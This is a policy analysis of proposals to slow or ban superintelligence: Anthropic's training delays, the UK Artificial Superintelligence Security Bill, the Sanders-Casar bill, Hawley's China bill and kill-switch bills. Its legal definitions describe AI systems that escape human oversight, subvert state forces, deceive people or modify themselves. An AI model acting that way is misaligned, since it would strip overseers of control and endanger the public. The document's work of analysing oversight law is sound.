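| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research speeds up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
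| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can still develop methods to use when training begins. Amodei called six weeks a long time compared with the gap between rival companies. Anthropic can therefore lose much of its lead through a delay that makes little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system.

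The waiting period does more because it would apply repeatedly. Researchers would always work with AI assistants two weeks behind the best available, so each new model would arrive a little later. But the estimate assumes that the rule stays in force while AI research accelerates, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The calculation for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

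Lifland welcomed both steps but thought them far too small. He expects that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, wants its benefits, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

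Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and says this works best when Anthropic is the leading company. Mowshowitz replied that by trying to stay ahead, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence. He doesn't think its safety practices are good enough to make up for that.

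### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

A slowdown could also give the leading companies a lasting advantage. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader version of this argument on the day the employees published their letter. He presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

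Limits on automated research could contribute to that kind of control. The leading companies have already used AI systems to improve their models. If a law restricted such work, a newcomer would have to catch up using human researchers, whom the leaders can afford to pay more. Inspections and risk reports would also take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Some of the people asking for these measures work for companies that might benefit. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger.

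How a rule affects competition depends on its design. Amodei's waiting period would mainly burden the company with the best model, because companies with weaker models could keep using them for research. If the leader were two months ahead, waiting 60 to 90 days could erase most of the advantage its newest model gave it in the research race. IFP's thresholds would probably also affect the leader first and let others catch up. After that, however, a newcomer could not easily use better research to overtake the established companies, which would still have more chips and customers.

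Plan A would do the most to remove the leaders' technical advantage, because it would make them publish their algorithms. But it would also ban the release of weights for more advanced models, so people would have to use them in data centres that governments monitored. The critic of Plan A points out that it would cap computing power for consumer use with guaranteed privacy at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for use without that privacy. He worries less about today's companies gaining a monopoly than about two governments being able to watch almost everything people did with AI.

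One author replied that Plan A would still work fairly well without the ban on releasing weights and with much more private use. He also argued that the alternatives were worse, since Plan A would at least spread the best AI among more companies and countries. Another reader, unconvinced, argued that any group of governments and companies strong enough to carry out the plan could also carry out a version without its protections, and would have good reason to prefer it.

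## Bills in the UK Parliament and the US Congress

In September 2026, British and American legislators proposed laws to ban superintelligence. Both bills would regulate AI systems and what goes into building them. Neither would ban research into better algorithms, but the British bill would let ministers add such a ban later. An older American bill, from Senator Josh Hawley, would restrict research directly, but it covers only research with ties to China and is motivated by rivalry rather than safety.

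### How the British bill defines superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which presents a national ban as a first step toward an international one. The bill Sobel introduced may differ from the draft ControlAI released earlier. Pinsent Masons, for example, quotes a definition that refers to a system's "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

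ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft does not compare AI with human intelligence.

A court would therefore not have to decide whether a machine was smarter than people. A system that outperformed every living scientist would be legal if it could not threaten the state in this way, while a narrower system might be illegal if it could disable military and police networks. The definition still depends on an outcome, and it is difficult to test safely whether a system could defeat the army.

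Sobel had already proposed a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes his attempt to amend a cyber security bill so that ministers could order data centres to shut down in an emergency. His amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, which covered buildings and equipment but did not restrict research.

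### Whether a new training algorithm counts as a precursor

The draft would also restrict three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list certain items under each kind and could add others.

| Precursor | Items the draft requires | Could a new training algorithm count? |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Almost certainly not |
| Skill of an AI system | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | No, but a method that improves these skills could expose its inventors to prosecution |
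| Accelerant, a scientific or technological objective | Automated AI research | Yes, if AI systems do the work without enough human approval, or if ministers add human research to the list |

A resource has to be "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput" and an essential input to a process that helps to produce superintelligence. Compute easily meets both conditions, but an algorithm doesn't come in amounts. Measuring how much faster a model trains with a new method only measures the throughput of the chips. A new algorithm is also rarely essential, because a developer can usually get the same result from an older one by using more compute.

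The rules on resources also make little sense for algorithms. Large suppliers would have to record who received a resource, how much they received and what they planned to do with it. A cloud company can keep such a register, but a researcher who has published a paper cannot know how many people have used the idea in it. Even for compute, the draft requires only monitoring, with no limit on the size of a training run and, unlike ControlAI's earlier plan, no licences.

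The accelerant category comes much closer to covering research on algorithms. The draft defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Its examples include AI systems that choose architectures or training methods, generate training data, and design chips. Intentionally working on an accelerant would be a crime.

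An AI system has material autonomy only if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. If an engineer reads an AI system's proposal for a new training method and approves it before testing begins, the work is probably legal. ControlAI's earlier rule against AIs improving AIs left open whether such work was allowed, and the draft resolves this in the companies' favour. The draft does not require the engineer to understand the proposal, so formal approval might be enough.

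The initial list of accelerants does not include human research on algorithms, but the Home Secretary could add it. An accelerant only has to be an objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible, and "cutting the compute needed to train general-purpose models tenfold" seems to qualify. Ministers could then make such research a crime by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament.

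The draft seems intended to require both Houses of Parliament to approve any new accelerant, but it contains what looks like a numbering error. The clause that requires their approval refers to itself instead of to the clause that gives the power to add accelerants. Under a literal reading, new accelerants would follow the draft's default procedure, in which regulations stand unless Parliament objects. A judge might correct such an obvious error, and the introduced version may already have done so.

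### When human researchers could break the law

Suppose a team at a British university finds a training method that makes language models better at everything, including hacking. The team did not set out to improve hacking, so it probably has not broken the law intentionally. But the draft also makes it an offence to be reckless about the risk of helping to develop superintelligence. If someone's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or is "materially connected with" one, the court presumes that the risk was substantial.

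A court could not convict the team on that presumption alone. A prosecutor would also have to show that the team had failed to consider the risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Breaking the Home Secretary's rules on precautions could be enough to establish recklessness. Those rules would require developers to filter their training data, avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour, and watch for general abilities that might carry over into a precursor skill.

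The draft has less effect on a method that only reduces the compute needed for training. If the university team halves the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, no model becomes better at hacking until somebody uses the saved compute to train a stronger one. Yet methods like this are the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research.

Some ordinary commercial work would be at greater legal risk than the university team's research. The draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence. A security company might train an AI system to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, and report the weak points. The company would be deliberately improving the system's ability to gain unauthorised access, which is one of the listed skills. Good intentions are no defence under the draft, nor is showing that the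 work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

### British penalties and the duty to seek a treaty

People who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligence system could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same figures as in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. The maximum penalties would be the same for working on an accelerant, such as a system for automated research. Judges would have to consider how much control the person had over the project and what precautions they had taken.

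A conviction would also lead to the destruction of the project's models, data, research records, and any algorithms "specifically designed or adapted" for developing superintelligence. A court can order a company to delete its copy of an algorithm, but the order would have little effect if the company had already published the algorithm.

Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems without letting the company watch. If a system's dangerous capabilities were approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rules. The ban would also apply to government laboratories.

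The draft deals with accidental discoveries more fully than MIRI's treaty does. Within six months of the Act becoming law, ministers would have to create a scheme so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from reporting such discoveries. The scheme would protect only people who could show they had taken certain precautions. Whistleblowers who had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach could receive immunity.

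The government would also have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with monitoring and restriction of its precursors. It would have to host or co-host an international meeting of ministers at least twice a year and publish its negotiating aims in its first annual report. Ministers could meet these duties without securing a treaty, because that would also require other countries to agree.

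### The Sanders-Casar bill

The American bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between the bill's announcement and its publication. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would have made human-level AI illegal, and prosecutors could have argued that it covered some existing models. When the bill's text came out on 23 September, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described a ban on systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions would also ban AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

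The summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. New algorithm research could therefore make an existing model illegal. If a university published a cheap post-training method that turned a legal model into a superintelligence, the company that owned the model could be in possession of something illegal, even though the university might have done nothing wrong.

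The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that it defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same level at which ControlAI would require a training licence. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

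The pause would probably not affect most algorithm research, since a researcher who tests a new method on eight chips is not building a system of that size. It might even encourage such research, because better methods would be the main way to improve models without crossing the threshold. If the department took two years to staff and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run just below the limit would by then produce a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^25 operations at the start. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, the figure would be 10^27. A president or Senate that disliked the department could also leave its posts empty, which would extend the pause, though presumably neither would want that.

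The part of the bill closest to research concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. If it is a ban, its scope depends heavily on how the department interprets the list, because current chatbots can already deceive people. In either case, the rule concerns what a system can do, so it would not cover a person who invented a better training method.

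The department would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or pause could get up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

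Sanders and Casar justify their proposal partly by pointing to the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outpaced their safeguards. It also cites the summer's hacking incidents, including OpenAI's, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover, and argues that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That last claim was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training, but the sponsors want more than a short pause that the company could end whenever it liked.

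Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

### Hawley's bill on research with China

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek was drawing attention for strong models trained at low cost. The bill would ban trade in AI technology between the US and China and American investment in Chinese AI. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations that the bill covers.

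This is the only one of the three bills that directly restricts research by people on algorithms, and it does so regardless of how dangerous the research is. An American professor could violate it by working with a covered Chinese laboratory on a 1% improvement in training efficiency, or on making AI safer. The bill would not stop the same professor from looking for a route to superintelligence with colleagues in California. Hawley wanted to keep American methods and money out of China's AI industry, not to slow American research.

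The bill's definitions are broad. Its text, published on the US government's site govinfo, takes a term from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and extends it to semiconductors, circuit boards, operating systems, graphics chips and hard drives. US export-control law covers technical information as well as goods, so a training method could fall under the definition even if nothing was shipped.

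Critics objected that the bill would harm American research, and the history of the field partly supports them. In 2015 a Microsoft team in Beijing introduced residual connections, which let engineers train much deeper neural networks, and Google's researchers built them into the transformer two years later. DeepSeek has also published many of its methods. Cutting ties with Chinese laboratories could make American researchers slower to learn what those laboratories discover next. The counterargument is that knowledge also flows to China, and a country that believes it is ahead may expect to lose more from sharing than it gains.

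Hawley's approach has a different fault for people who fear superintelligence no matter who builds it. It gives the United States and China a reason to race each other, and it would end much of the contact between their researchers that a treaty like MIRI's would rely on.

### Lost benefits and lost ground

Opponents of a superintelligence ban argue that it would give up medical and economic gains that nobody can yet measure. A system better than people at most intellectual work could also be better at finding drugs, and if so, patients those drugs would have saved would die during a ten-year delay. This is a serious loss if someone can build such a system safely. The sponsors think nobody can at present, and if they are right, the patients would not get the drugs even without a ban.

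Sobel told Parliament that AI had vast potential benefits for science and medicine, but that superintelligence would be an entity in its own right and not a tool. Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause in Casar's bill should not affect AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's advanced but specialised system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it used far less than 10^25 operations in training.

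That answer is less convincing for general models, because scientists increasingly use the same large language models as everyone else, and the American bill would pause those models. Researchers could presumably keep using existing models, but they would wait longer for better ones.

The British draft could affect medicine through its rules on training data. The ability to independently design a biological weapon is one of the precursor skills, and much of the knowledge involved is also useful for designing vaccines. A developer that filtered out the dangerous material might end up with a worse medical model. To limit such losses, the draft would require the Home Secretary to explain to Parliament, before making the rules, why they were no stricter than the danger required, and then to review that explanation at least every six months.

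The objection about competitiveness is that a country that stops first may hand the advantage to its rival. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would make it American policy to seek such an agreement through diplomacy and export controls, but the pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one. The alternative is for companies to set their own limits, and Casar said that no other industry works that way.

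Britain has less to lose in such a race and less influence on it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the draft would not punish work done wholly abroad, so the company could move its most advanced projects to California. A superintelligence built there would still endanger Britain. The drafters seem to accept this, because the draft would require the government to prepare emergency plans for a superintelligence developed in another country. Their case for a national ban depends on the treaty it might lead to. Sobel pointed out in PoliticsHome that Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants AI safety to be part of its programme.

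Others who share the sponsors' fears would prefer a less drastic law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach". The definition gives him some reason for caution, because without an agreed list of human cognitive domains, nobody can say when a machine has surpassed people in most of them. To address this, the sponsors combine the definition with a training threshold, which an inspector can at least check, and a list of dangerous abilities, and they leave the details to the new department.

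### The chances of passing

The British bill is very unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, so it has no guaranteed government support and competes for very little parliamentary time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explained the day before he introduced it that such bills usually have little chance of passing and often serve to raise awareness. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses, and supporting the campaign does not commit them to vote for prison sentences.

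When Sanders and Casar published their bill, the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, and Hawley his. A superintelligence ban would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so the Sanders-Casar bill has almost no chance of becoming law before he leaves office in 2029. Hawley's bill better fits Trump's view of AI as a race with China, but it would cut American companies off from a large market and from Chinese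 models that many of them use.

Bills about finished models have had an easier start. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a proposal by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. The companies would have to build the means to do so and report incidents. A 2025 Senate bill, S.2938, applies when a developer "deploys" an advanced system. The text on congress.wiki defines this as releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving outsiders access, including by publishing an open-source model. Publishing a paper that describes a better way to train the model would not count as deployment.
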